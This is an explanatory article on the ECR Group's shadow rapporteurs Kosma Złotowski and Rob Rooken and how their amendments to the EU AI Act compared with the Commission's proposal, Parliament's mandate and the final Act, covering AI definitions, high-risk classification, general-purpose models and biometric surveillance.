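# The ECR Group's shadow rapporteurs on the EU AI Act: Kosma Złotowski and Rob Rooken

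## Who the two shadow rapporteurs were and how the joint committee worked

Kosma Złotowski and Rob Rooken were the members of the European Parliament who followed the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act for the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR Group), a right-wing political group. Złotowski, from Poland, followed it in the committee on the internal market and consumer protection (IMCO), and Rooken, from the Netherlands, in the committee on civil liberties, justice and home affairs (LIBE). The two committees sat and voted on the Act as one joint committee. In June 2022 the two men signed 141 amendments there. Złotowski mainly wanted a narrower law with lighter duties, while Rooken wanted wider bans and stronger rights for people whom AI systems affect.

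### The Commission's proposal

The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, published its proposal for the Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk. The Commission wanted to ban a few practices in the highest risk category, including social scoring by public authorities and, with exceptions, live facial recognition by the police in public places.

The next tier was high-risk systems, which companies could sell if the systems met requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and testing. A system could be high-risk because it was a safety component of a product that EU law already regulated, such as a machine or a medical device, or because Annex III listed its use, such as recruitment or credit scoring. For some other systems, the Commission wanted only to ensure that people knew when they were dealing with a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. It left nearly all remaining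 systems free of new duties.

Parliament kept this scheme in the version it adopted two years later. *European Parliament adopts AI Act with overwhelming majority* (2023), from the lawyers' association SCL, explains that companies' duties still depended on the level of risk. The borders between the tiers therefore affect which duties a company has, and many of the two men's amendments would have moved one of those borders.

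### How Parliament amends a law

A proposal of this kind becomes law only when Parliament and the Council, which is made up of the member states' ministers, agree on the same text. In Parliament, a committee does most of the work on the proposal. It appoints a rapporteur, who drafts a report proposing changes to the Commission's text, and any member may then propose further amendments. The other political groups each name a shadow rapporteur to follow the proposal.

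A shadow rapporteur tables amendments for his group and advises it how to vote, but he has no veto. His main asset is a seat in the closed meetings where the rapporteurs and shadows merge competing amendments into "compromise amendments". When the committee adopts a compromise, the individual amendments on the same point normally fall without a vote of their own. Most of what a shadow tables is therefore never voted on separately, and a reader has to compare texts to find out whether an idea survived.

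The AI Act involved more rapporteurs and committees than usual. According to the official report of the European Parliament (2023), it had two rapporteurs, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache, both appointed on 1 December 2021. Five more committees gave opinions. Three of them (legal affairs, industry and culture) were "associated committees", which have the decisive say over provisions within their exclusive remit. The other two, transport and environment, could only advise.

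### Złotowski and Rooken

Złotowski belonged to Law and Justice, which governed Poland until December 2023. For almost all of the negotiation, his party therefore also had ministers in the Council, Parliament's counterpart in the talks. Rooken belonged to JA21, a small Dutch conservative party founded in 2020.

The ECR Group named Złotowski and Rooken as its shadow rapporteurs in two press statements. In the first, *EU regulation addresses concerns of AI critics*, issued after the committee vote of May 2023, Złotowski spoke mostly about what AI could do for the economy. He argued that anyone serious about a shorter working week has to want higher productivity, which AI can supply. He also complained of "extreme views" about the technology in the preceding months. Rooken thought people were probably underestimating its impact and praised Parliament for trying to protect fundamental rights.

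The difference was sharper a month later, in the ECR Group's *Parliament position on AI Act a great starting point for negotiations*. Złotowski called the text a good starting point for further amendments, especially on innovation. Rooken wanted the Council to leave the part on live facial recognition alone. He hoped that ministers would share Parliament's concern about it, and said that "mass surveillance of innocent citizens must be prevented". The group's staff may well have polished these press quotations, but the difference between the two men matches the amendments that each had tabled a year before.

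Neither Złotowski nor Rooken was a full member of the joint committee, and the European Parliament listed both as substitutes in its record of the final committee vote. Złotowski was a full member of the transport committee, and on 12 July 2022 he voted for its opinion on the Act. The opinion passed by 37 votes to 1, with 4 abstentions.

### From draft report to law

Benifei and Tudorache's draft report is dated 20 April 2022 and runs to 161 pages (European Parliament, 2022). More than 3,000 amendments from the groups followed on 13 June, in nine documents.

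The joint committee debated the amendments on 30 June. According to the European Parliament's *Minuti* (2022), the minutes of that meeting, the whole session lasted 59 minutes, so the debate probably wasn't detailed. Members from the centre-right, the social democrats, the liberals, the Greens and The Left spoke, as did a Commission official, but nobody from the ECR Group did. Neither Złotowski nor Rooken, who had tabled their amendments seventeen days earlier, is on the attendance list. Their absence doesn't show much about their involvement, because the compromise meetings that follow such a debate matter more, and a shadow rapporteur who misses the debate may still work diligently in those meetings.

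The joint committee discussed the file once more, on 26 October 2022. The groups then negotiated behind closed doors for six months and reached a political deal on 27 April 2023. The joint committee voted on 11 May, and the full Parliament on 14 June, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported that the plenary changed nothing in the committee's text, though members had tried. *Amendments* (2023), from HowTheyVote.eu, a website that republishes Parliament's voting data, lists 28 separate votes that day, ten of them on the article that contains the bans.

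The text of 14 June 2023 was Parliament's negotiating mandate for talks with the member states. After approving it, members agreed to Tudorache's request to send the file back to the committee so that negotiations could start, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act ***I (vote)* (2023) shows. The first trilogue, a closed negotiation between Parliament, the Council and the Commission, began the same evening, according to Agence Europe, a Brussels news service. The last one ended on 8 December after more than 37 hours.

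The joint committee approved the negotiated text on 13 February 2024 by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, as the news service reported in *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*. The plenary approved it on 13 March. In the text adopted that day, the European Parliament (2024) stated that its new position replaced the amendments of June 2023. These amendments therefore have no legal force, but they are still useful as evidence of what Parliament wanted before it bargained with governments, and for judging what the two shadow rapporteurs achieved inside Parliament.

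The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. A second law, the AI Omnibus, simplifies and delays parts of it. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and Parliament approved it in June 2026.

### How the ECR Group voted

Both shadow rapporteurs voted for the joint committee's report on 11 May 2023. The official count was 83 in favour, 7 against and 12 abstentions. Some press accounts differ by one vote, but the names in the European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2023) add up to 83.

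The three full ECR members who took part in the joint committee's vote did not all follow the shadow rapporteurs: Jadwiga Wiśniewska of Poland voted in favour, Eugen Jurzyca of Slovakia voted against, and Vincenzo Sofo of Italy abstained. Without its two substitutes, the group would have been evenly split. A shadow rapporteur's advice is not binding, and groups on the right of the Parliament tend to give their national delegations a good deal of freedom.

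On the day of the plenary vote in June 2023, the ECR Group welcomed the mandate and quoted both men in support of it. This is evidence of the group's public position, but not of how many of its members followed it.

Parliament adopted the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, but the ECR Group's reservations were clear in the vote. HowTheyVote.eu's *Artificial Intelligence Act* lists 38 ECR members voting for the law, 8 voting against, 13 abstaining and 9 not voting. Among members who took part, 64 per cent of the ECR Group supported it, compared with 97 per cent of the centre-right European People's Party and 77 per cent of Identity and Democracy, the group further to the right. Support was lower only in The Left, where many members thought the protections were too weak.

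The national totals also narrow down how the two shadow rapporteurs voted. Among Polish members, 43 voted for the law, none voted against it, one abstained and eight did not vote, so Złotowski did not vote against it. Among Dutch members, 22 voted for it, four voted against it, none abstained and three did not vote, so Rooken did not abstain, but he could have voted for the law, voted against it or not voted.

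### The amendments in numbers

Parltrack, a website that collects the records of individual members, lists about ten times as many amendments for Złotowski as for Rooken. Its page *272 Amendments of Kosma ZŁOTOWSKI related to 2021/0106(COD)* covers three committees, while all 27 amendments in *Activities of Rob ROOKEN related to 2021/0106(COD)* come from the joint committee.

| Committee | Date of the amendments | Złotowski | Rooken |
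|---|---|---|---|
| Legal affairs | 24 March 2022 | 81 | 0 |
| Transport | 4 May 2022 | 77 | 0 |
| Joint committee | 13 June 2022 | 114 | 27 |

Many of Złotowski's 272 amendments are repeats. More than sixty of his 77 transport amendments concern provisions he had already tried to change in the legal affairs committee, mostly in the same words, and many of them appear again in the joint committee. One change on cybersecurity, to the 51st recital of the preamble, is in all three lists. Two of his joint committee amendments, numbers 1271 and 1275, are identical, so he tabled 113 different ones there.

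The fair comparison is therefore 113 to 27, which is still lopsided. Tabling in several committees is an ordinary tactic, though, because an idea that fails in one may get through in another, and a committee's opinion gives it some weight.

Złotowski did not carry all his earlier proposals over to the joint committee. His proposal to halve the maximum fines is only in the legal affairs list. In the joint committee he also added some of his most rights-minded proposals, including a duty to explain decisions made with the help of a high-risk system. Someone who read only the two earlier lists would think he was more single-minded about deregulation than he was.

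The two men's amendments differ more in subject than in number. Fourteen of Rooken's 27 concern Article 5, on banned practices, compared with nine of the 114 Złotowski tabled in the joint committee. Złotowski tabled 19 there on three articles that set technical requirements for high-risk systems, covering risk management, data and logging. Rooken tabled none on those articles. He concentrated on a few issues, most of them about surveillance and individual rights, while Złotowski sought changes to almost all of the proposal, including the composition of the new European board and the secrecy obligations of the bodies that certify AI systems.

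All these numbers count the amendments a member signed, so Złotowski did not necessarily write the ones in his list. Several members can sign the same amendment, and Parltrack's lists do not show who else did. Parliament's own documents print the signatories above each text. For example, four social democrats signed the first entry in the European Parliament's *Amendments 310* (2022), a set from the legal affairs committee.

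### What happened in the closed meetings

The public record shows what Złotowski and Rooken each tabled in June 2022 and what the joint committee adopted in May 2023, but almost nothing of the work in between. The rapporteurs and shadows met without published minutes, so outsiders cannot tell what either man asked for, what he gave up in return, or how often he attended. The committee's roll call of 11 May does not show this either, because it gives names only for the vote on the report as a whole.

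Similar wording in an MEP's amendment and the adopted text is weaker evidence of that MEP's influence than it seems. In the transport committee, Złotowski proposed to treat AI in traffic and energy networks as high-risk only where a failure "would directly cause significant harm to the health, natural environment or safety" of people. The committee's opinion, printed in the European Parliament's official report, contains exactly that phrase. He may have persuaded the committee, but other members may have tabled the same sentence, and lobbyists often send one draft to several offices. Josianne Cutajar, who wrote the opinion, listed Google, Amazon, Airbus and the consumer organisation BEUC among those who had given her input.

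The same doubt applies to the ECR Group's own claims of success, such as its claim that the compromise text included its proposals on regulatory sandboxes, where firms test new systems under a regulator's supervision. The group sat in the meetings, so it is well placed to know, but it also has every reason to take credit. Where an amendment by Złotowski or Rooken matches the adopted text, the safest reading is that he backed an idea that succeeded. Showing that it succeeded because of him would require evidence from the meetings themselves.

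## What should count as AI, and which systems as high-risk

The Act's heaviest duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. Złotowski tried to narrow both the definition of AI and the high-risk category. Rooken rewrote the definition of AI but tabled no amendments to the general test for high-risk status. In Annex III, the list of high-risk uses, he sought to change only the entry on biometric systems.

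### Three definitions of AI

The Commission's proposal counted software as AI if its developers had used at least one technique from Annex I and if it could generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people had set. Annex I listed three groups of techniques: machine learning; logic- and knowledge-based methods, including expert systems; and statistical methods, search and optimisation. The last group is very wide. For example, a spreadsheet that fits a trend line to last year's sales uses a statistical method to generate a prediction.

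The rapporteurs' draft relied on the broadest possible definition of AI, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*.

Złotowski's amendment 905 kept the link to Annex I but added conditions. The software had to behave intelligently, analysing its environment and acting with some autonomy towards specific goals. It also had to take in data, infer how to reach its objectives using data-driven models, and produce outputs that influence its surroundings.

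Almost all of this came from older texts. The opening comes from the Commission's April 2018 communication on AI. The three steps that follow come from a compromise text that Slovenia circulated in November 2021, when it chaired the Council. Parltrack shows that Złotowski had used the Slovenian steps unchanged in the legal affairs and transport committees, with inference by "learning, reasoning or modelling". The data-driven models appeared only in June 2022, and they narrow the definition more than anything else in the amendment.

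Rooken's amendment 903 is much longer. It describes systems designed by humans that, given a complex goal, perceive their environment, interpret data, reason about it and decide on the best action. It then lists machine learning, machine reasoning and robotics as the branches of the field. He took nearly every word from the December 2018 draft definition by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which advised the Commission. The group's final version, published in April 2019, added a mention of systems that use symbolic rules.

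The experts wanted to explain a field to policymakers, so their text makes an awkward legal test. A sentence on what AI includes "as a scientific discipline" is little help to a judge deciding whether a particular product counts as AI, and a developer could argue that its system's goal is too simple to be a "complex goal". Rooken also left Annex I in place, although his definition no longer referred to it.

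The ECR Group had no common position on how to define AI. The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List* (2023), prepared three days before the committee vote, lists Rooken as the only signatory of his definition. Eugen Jurzyca, Patryk Jaki, Vincenzo Sofo and Adam Bielan co-signed Złotowski's. Carlo Fidanza, an Italian member of the group, tabled a third. The joint committee had 22 rival versions of the definition, including the rapporteurs' own and two from other committees. Parliament votes first on the version that departs furthest from the original, and Rooken's was next after the compromise. The committee adopted the compromise, so the other versions fell.

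Złotowski also wanted to replace "user" with "deployer" as the term for a body that uses an AI system under its own authority. Hardly anyone disputed this smaller change. Centre-right, liberal and Green members tabled identical amendments, and the Act now uses "deployer".

### Hand-written rules in a benefits office

The practical difference between the definitions is clearest with a system that contains no machine learning. Suppose a benefits office uses a program made up of several hundred rules written by officials, such as one that grants a claim if a household's income and savings are each below a set limit and otherwise refuses it.

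Under the Commission's proposal, the program would probably be an AI system, because Annex I included expert systems and other logic-based methods. It would also be high-risk. The Commission explained in recital 37 that people who apply for benefits usually depend on them and are in a weak position relative to the authority (European Parliament, 2022). One of the legal affairs committee's amendments, printed in the same document, would have banned such systems altogether.

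Złotowski's amendments would have taken the program out of the law. Amendment 3018 replaced the logic- and knowledge-based group in Annex I with "other data-driven approaches". Amendment 3025 limited the statistical group to methods that extract decisions from data automatically. Officials who write rules from a statute are not extracting anything from data, so the program would have met neither the definition nor the list. His earlier amendments, from March and May 2022, would have kept it covered, because they left the logic group unchanged. They also added forecasting to the statistical group.

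Rooken's definition probably covers the program, since it lists knowledge representation under machine reasoning. A lawyer for the benefits office could still argue that checking a claim against fixed rules is not a complex goal, or that reading a form is not perceiving an environment.

There is a reasonable case for Złotowski's position. A claimant's lawyer can read and challenge written rules, and administrative law already governs the decisions, whereas a model trained on past cases may be opaque even to its developers. But simple rules can do just as much damage. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used little more than income averaging, raised unlawful debts against hundreds of thousands of people. A law meant to protect claimants has little reason to treat them differently according to the technique used to refuse their claims.

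Parliament dropped Annex I and described AI as "a machine-based system", a phrase the OECD had used since 2019 and which is also in the Act. Parltrack's *Activities of Nicola BEER related to 2021/0106(COD)* shows that Beer, a German liberal, had proposed this wording in the industry committee, without any list of techniques. The Act's definition, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 3 Definitions*, also requires the system to infer from its input how to generate outputs.

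The Act's 12th recital excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, so the benefits program is probably outside the law, as Złotowski wanted. But it also includes logic-based systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge, which he had tried to remove. An expert system that works out new conclusions from its rules may therefore still count as AI.

### General-purpose systems

The proposal classified systems by their intended purpose, meaning the use the provider had specified. A large language model doesn't fit this scheme well, because its developer may not have a particular use in mind. The Commission's proposal had no rules for such systems, and Open Future's *IMCO LIBE draft report* pointed out that the rapporteurs' draft of April 2022 had none either.

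Złotowski's proposals were generous to developers. Under amendment 966, a general-purpose AI system would have no intended purpose in the legal sense. Amendment 2284 would add an article stating that selling or using such a system did not by itself bring it under the Act. Anyone who put the system to a regulated purpose, or built it into a product with such a purpose, would become the provider and take on the provider's duties. The article would apply whether or not the system was open source.

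This article, too, came from Slovenia's text of November 2021. By June 2022 the Council had begun to move away from it. In May, France, which held the Council presidency after Slovenia, had proposed that developers of general-purpose systems should themselves meet some of the high-risk requirements.

A firm with ten employees might build a credit-scoring tool on a large company's language model. Under amendment 2284, the firm would have to account for the quality of the training data and the model's accuracy, while the company that chose the data and trained the model would have no duties. Złotowski saw part of this problem, and his amendment 717 added a recital under which suppliers of general-purpose systems should cooperate "as appropriate" with the firms that build on them. But recitals only guide interpretation, and a small customer has little power to make a large supplier cooperate.

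The article also covered anyone who "uses" a general-purpose system for a regulated purpose. An employer that pasted applications into a chatbot and asked it to choose the best candidate could have become a provider, with duties designed for software companies. This result is odd because the member otherwise wanted to spare small firms.

ChatGPT came out five months after Złotowski tabled these amendments, and the idea that a model's developer should have no duties lost most of its support in Parliament. The Act has a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models, which Springlex's copy defines as models that display "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Their providers must:

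- keep technical documentation and give information to firms that build on the model;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Open-source models are exempt from the documentation and information duties unless they pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of computation. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

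The final Act includes the other half of Złotowski's idea. Under Article 25, a company that changes the purpose of a general-purpose system so that the system becomes high-risk is treated as its provider. In amendment 2031, Złotowski had proposed a similar rule for all AI systems. So the Act puts duties on both companies in the example, while he would have put them only on the smaller one.

### A narrower test for high-risk status

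The Commission's proposal classified every use listed in Annex III as high-risk without further inquiry. This rule is easy to apply, but it treats a trivial tool in a listed field like a dangerous one. The transport committee's opinion, published by the European Parliament (2022), praised the proposal as a "selective approach" under which rules would apply only where threats may occur, but Złotowski thought it was not selective enough.

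His amendment 1441 made a listed system high-risk only if it posed a risk of harm to physical health and safety or to human rights. Read literally, this condition would exclude few listed systems, because almost any system that sorts job applicants or borrowers poses some risk to their rights. Parliament's mandate went further and required a "significant" risk.

The word "physical" could have had a larger effect. Software that times a warehouse worker's every movement may cause stress long before it causes an injury, and a lawyer could bring the software under the Act only by describing that stress as a violation of rights. When Rooken rewrote the definition of a serious incident, however, he added damage to mental health and wellbeing.

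The major change, Amendment 1444, removed high-risk status from any system whose intended purpose showed that its output was "a recommendation requiring a human intervention" before it became a decision. It also exempted systems that did not lead to autonomous decisions or actions. Złotowski tabled identical text in all three committees.

The exemption also applied outside Annex III, to AI in products that other EU laws regulate, so software that reads scans and advises a radiologist could have escaped the high-risk requirements. It would also have left some Annex III entries with nothing to cover. The Commission's entry on courts covers systems that assist judges in researching and interpreting facts and law, and amendment 1444 exempted assistance. Złotowski's amendment to the recital on courts still described AI that assists judges as high-risk, so his two amendments contradicted each other.

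In Amendment 734, he proposed that anti-fraud tools should be neither classed as high-risk nor banned. He put this in a recital, which could hardly have overridden the articles. Its reference to protecting consumers suggests that he had banks and payment companies in mind, but "designed to combat fraud" could also describe software that looks for fraud among benefit claimants. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring model of this kind in the childcare benefits scandal, in which it wrongly accused thousands of parents. The Act has a narrower exemption, which excludes systems that detect financial fraud from the credit scoring entry in its high-risk list.

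He also rewrote individual entries in Annex III:

| Use | Commission's proposal | Złotowski's amendments | Adopted Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic and in water, gas, heating and electricity supply | Only if failure would directly cause significant harm (3090) | No such condition; critical digital infrastructure added |
| Managing workers | Promotion, dismissal, task allocation and monitoring | Conditions on individual behaviour or traits and on likely harm or serious concern (3113) | Task allocation only if based on individual behaviour or traits |
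| Credit | Creditworthiness and credit scores, except small providers' own systems | Low-value credit for movable goods also exempt (3130) | Neither exemption |
| Insurance | Not listed | Premiums, underwriting and claims, except low-value property insurance (3144) | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |

The credit exemption would have covered, for example, credit for buying a washing machine in instalments. In amendment 574, Złotowski argued only that such loans do not cause high risk. That may be true of a single refusal, but people with little money rely most on small loans, and a lender may use the same model for thousands of them.

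The law on infrastructure has since moved somewhat closer to his position. The AI Omnibus narrows the term "safety component". According to Lynx Legal's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the term no longer covers systems that only assist users, optimise performance or automate processes, as long as their failure poses no health or physical risk. Amendment 3090 would have exempted more, because it did not treat a component as high-risk if its failure caused only minor or indirect harm. The text published by the Council of the EU (2026) presents the Omnibus as a way to ease compliance without reducing protection.

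Złotowski did not always narrow the list of high-risk systems. His insurance entry was wider than the one in the Act, because it included car insurance and claims handling. He again borrowed from Slovenia's compromise text, which had already added insurance to Annex III, but he added an exception for low-value property.

He also widened the Commission's power to add new uses to Annex III. The proposal let it do so because of risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and amendment 1483 added harm to the natural environment. Parliament's mandate included the environment as a ground for adding uses, but the Act does not. Złotowski's addition might have had little effect, because his general test in amendment 1441 left the environment out. The Commission could have listed a use because it polluted rivers, but a system with that use would still not have counted as high-risk if it posed no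 risk to people. Amendment 1500 also told the Commission to consider how likely people were to misuse a system, as well as to use it.

### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose 400 people apply for a job. A program scores and ranks their applications. A recruiter reads the top 20, invites six applicants to an interview and hires one.

The program would have been high-risk under the Commission's proposal, because Annex III included tools that screen or filter applications. In the transport committee, Złotowski tried to limit this entry to systems made for the "sole purpose" of recruitment, which would have left out general personnel software with a ranking function. He didn't table that change in the joint committee.

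He hardly needed it there. Under amendment 1444, the provider could describe the ranking as a recommendation and point out that a recruiter makes every appointment. The program would then not be high-risk, even though its ranking had in effect decided the 380 applications that nobody read.

The program would almost certainly remain high-risk under Parliament's mandate, since losing a job opportunity because of a biased score is a significant harm. A provider that disagreed would have to notify the national authority, which would have three months to object.

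The final text, published by the Council of the EU (2024), also allows exceptions. Under Article 6(3) a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing" the outcome of a decision. It must also fit one of four descriptions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task;
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed;
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
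- it does preparatory work for an assessment.

A program that only converts applications into a common format could qualify, but the ranking program cannot. It scores applicants on their personal data, which is profiling, and a system that profiles people is always high-risk.

The main objection to amendment 1444 is that people tend to follow a machine's recommendation, especially when they are busy and the machine is usually right. The Commission had anticipated this in Article 14 of its proposal, which required the people who oversee a high-risk system to remain aware of "automation bias", particularly where the system gives recommendations for human decisions. Amendment 1444 would have exempted most of the systems this requirement was written for, and Złotowski never proposed changing the requirement.

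His side can fairly reply that a tool that corrects spelling in a recruiter's notes doesn't deserve the same treatment as one that rejects applicants, and that a law that treats them alike wastes money and discourages useful software. The rules should follow a system's real effect on decisions. But this argument supports Article 6(3) better than it supports amendment 1444, which depended on who formally took the decision. The EU's Court of Justice also looked at real effect when it held in December 2023, under data protection law, that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

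However, a system's real effect is harder to establish than a signature on a form. Under the Act, the provider first assesses its own system and must document that assessment. A provider that would save money by finding no material influence has an incentive to do so.

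## Facial recognition and the rights of people affected by AI

The two shadow rapporteurs were closer on surveillance than on the high-risk test. Rooken wanted to ban remote biometric identification without exceptions. Złotowski kept some exceptions for the police but deleted the one for finding criminal suspects. Both also proposed rights for people affected by AI systems. Złotowski sometimes went further than Rooken on these rights, although he otherwise wanted lighter duties.

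### Police searches in public places

Remote biometric identification compares people's faces, or other bodily data such as their gait, with a database in order to identify them at a distance. Under Article 5 of the Commission's proposal, police could use it live in publicly accessible places for only three purposes:

- to look for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
- to prevent an imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack;
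- to find, identify or prosecute people suspected of certain offences with a maximum sentence of at least three years.

A member state first had to pass a law allowing such searches. A judge or an independent authority then had to approve each one, although in an urgent case police could start the search and request approval afterwards.

*European Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban*, published by the digital rights network EDRi, points out that this ban covered only live use by the police. Officers could still film a demonstration and identify people in the recording a day later. A supermarket could scan its customers' faces live, subject only to data protection law.

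Rooken's amendment 1236 removed the limit to "real-time" systems, so the ban would also cover recorded footage. It would have banned selling the systems too. Amendments 1251, 1262 and 1270 deleted the three exceptions. Amendments 1352, 1369 and 1385 deleted the rules on proportionality, approval and national laws, which would be unnecessary under a ban without exceptions. Parltrack prints deleted and new words together, so its copy does not show whether Rooken's ban still applied only to law enforcement. If it did, it would not have covered the supermarket's cameras.

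Campaigners had asked for most of this before Rooken did. A joint statement published by Amnesty International (2021) called for removing the same exceptions. EDRi's *Joint civil society recommendations for an EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), which came out a month before Rooken tabled his amendments, asked for a ban on live and later identification by anyone, and on the sale of products for it. EDRi also wanted a clause against services like Clearview AI, which has collected billions of photographs from the internet. Rooken's amendment 1291 would have banned police from using private biometric databases.

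He had allies in Parliament too, mostly to his left. Liberals, social democrats and Greens were pressing for a ban on biometric recognition, according to Biometric Update's *European Parliament asks for proposed amendments to AI Act and gets thousands*. The campaign Reclaim Your Face reported that one of the two rapporteurs had promised amendments for a fuller ban.

Złotowski's position was more unusual. Amendment 1271 deleted the exception for suspects, and amendment 1282 added one for missing persons, especially minors and people with conditions that affect memory or communication. The Commission's text would have let police use facial recognition to look for a missing child, but not for an 80-year-old with dementia who had wandered off, unless she might be the victim of a crime. He had tabled both changes in the legal affairs committee in March 2022, so the deletion was unlikely to have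 been a mistake. Amendments 1360 and 1389 also required police use and national laws to respect the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and other human rights texts, though the Charter already bound the authorities in these cases.

The differences are easiest to see in four searches. "Yes" assumes that the police meet the other conditions, such as approval by a judge.

| Search in a public place | Commission | Rooken | Złotowski | Parliament's mandate | Adopted Act |
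|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live, for a missing adult with dementia | Only as a potential crime victim | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Live, to stop an imminent attack | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Live, for a murder suspect | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| In recorded footage, for a murder suspect | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with a court's approval | Yes, usually with approval |

Złotowski also wanted to make clear that unlocking a phone is not remote identification. His amendment 1050 excluded systems that only confirm that a person is who they claim to be, or that check identity for access to a service, a device or premises. According to Parltrack, Svenja Hahn, a German liberal and fellow shadow rapporteur, proposed nearly the same words for a recital. EDRi also left phone unlocking and passport gates out of its proposed ban, and the Act makes the same distinction. But one of Złotowski's recitals,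 in amendment 400, would have exempted such identity checks from the whole law, including its rules on accuracy.

### The dispute over police exceptions

The centre-right European People's Party tried to restore exceptions for the police when the plenary voted in June 2023. The argument for these exceptions is that a brief search, approved by a judge, does little harm to passers-by compared with the harm it may prevent. Under a complete ban, police with a photograph of an abducted child could not use facial recognition to look for the child on the station's cameras.

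EDRi answers that a system cannot look for one person without scanning everyone who walks past, and that people who know they may be scanned behave less freely, even if the system deletes their data at once. This harm is serious, though scanning one station for a few hours is much less harmful than scanning a whole city permanently. The harder problem is keeping the exceptions rare. A city has to install the cameras and software before the emergency, and once it has paid for them, each further use costs little. A judge can refuse a particular search but does not decide how many cameras the city buys.

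The plenary rejected the centre-right's amendments, as Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position* reported. Its mandate banned live identification in public places by anyone, including private companies. According to Pingen's *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (2023), the mandate also banned later identification, except when police were prosecuting serious crimes and had court authorisation.

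Rooken had got most of what he wanted. In the ECR Group's statement that day, he said Europe should "not allow the use of facial recognition in public spaces". He mentioned only live systems when he appealed to the Council, and he did not criticise the exception for recorded footage, which his amendments would have ruled out. Parltrack lists one speech by him in a plenary debate on the Act.

The Council did not share his concern. Governments wanted their police to have some freedom to use live identification, and during the trilogues Parliament considered allowing some of it in return for concessions elsewhere, according to Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions*. Article 5 of the Act again allows police to use live identification to find victims, prevent threats and locate suspects, although both men had deleted the search for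 suspects. It adds searches for missing persons, as Złotowski had proposed. A suspect's offence must now carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. In urgent cases, police must request approval within 24 hours.

When police search recorded footage for a particular suspect or convicted person, Article 26 requires them to request approval within 48 hours. They do not need approval for the first identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the offence. This exception is wide, because police often search footage to identify an unknown person.

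Member states can still adopt Rooken's ban on live identification. EDRi's *How to fight Biometric Mass Surveillance after the AI Act* notes that any of them may ban live identification by police completely and extend the ban to private companies.

### Emotion recognition, categorisation and social scoring

Amendment 1297 would have banned the sale and use of emotion recognition systems, which infer feelings or intentions from bodily data. Amendment 1305 would have banned the use of biometric categorisation systems, which sort people by traits such as sex, age, hair colour or ethnic origin. Rooken allowed no exceptions to either ban. The second would have covered both software that guesses a person's religion from their face and a till that estimates whether a customer is old enough to buy beer. The campaigners' joint statement of 2021 opposed categorisation only in public places or by sensitive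 and protected characteristics.

Rooken also listed some of the same systems as high-risk, which would make them legal subject to conditions. Amendment 3065 covered live and later identification, amendment 3072 covered categorisation, and amendment 3049 widened the heading to biometric profiling. The two sets of amendments are compatible for identification, because the ban would apply in public places and the high-risk rules elsewhere, such as inside a company's offices. They conflict for categorisation, which amendment 1305 would have banned everywhere. The high-risk entry for categorisation was probably a fallback in case the committee rejected the ban. The Act avoids this conflict by treating biometric systems as high-risk only where other law permits their use.

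Złotowski did not propose banning AI that reads people's emotions or sorts them into categories. His amendment 2069 would have let people contest the result when a high-risk system did either. This is weak protection against a system that doesn't work, because people would first have to learn of the result. A job applicant, for example, would have to learn that the software had rated her as insincere.

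EUbusiness reported that the mandate banned emotion recognition in schools, in workplaces, by the police and at borders, as well as categorisation by sensitive characteristics. The Act bans emotion recognition only in schools and workplaces, with an exception for medical and safety reasons. It bans categorisation that uses biometric data to infer a person's race, religion, philosophical beliefs, politics, union membership, sexual orientation or sex life, so the till is legal. The Act partly matches Rooken's clause on private databases by banning the indiscriminate collection of facial images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases, but it does not generally ban police from using a private database.

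The Commission's proposed ban on social scoring covered public authorities that rated people's trustworthiness over time and then treated them badly in unrelated settings or out of proportion to what they had done. Rooken's amendment 1196 replaced trustworthiness with any scoring or classification related to social behaviour or personality, and his amendment 1221 added a general ban on scores that disproportionately restricted fundamental rights. Złotowski's amendments 1207 and 1218 added "preferential" treatment to the ban, so a city could not give well-behaved residents a shorter wait for housing. This makes sense, because shortening the wait for some tenants lengthens it for others. Neither the mandate nor the Act included this change, but both extended the ban to private companies.

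### Impact assessments

A fundamental rights impact assessment is a written study that an organisation makes, before using a system, of how it may affect people's rights. The Commission's proposal did not require one. EDRi's *Introduce obligations on users of high-risk AI systems* (2022) argued that developers cannot foresee every setting where customers will use their product. A face-matching system may pass every technical test and still lead to disproportionate surveillance in a particular shopping centre. The Dutch interior ministry had already developed an assessment for public bodies, and the Dutch minister for digitalisation asked in March 2022 whether the proposal's checks were enough.

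Rooken's amendments required both providers (amendment 1906) and users (amendment 2075) to carry out an assessment and publish the result. Amendment 2082 set out what users had to cover, including the system's purpose, its legality, its likely effect on rights, the risks for groups that face discrimination, and the steps to reduce harm.

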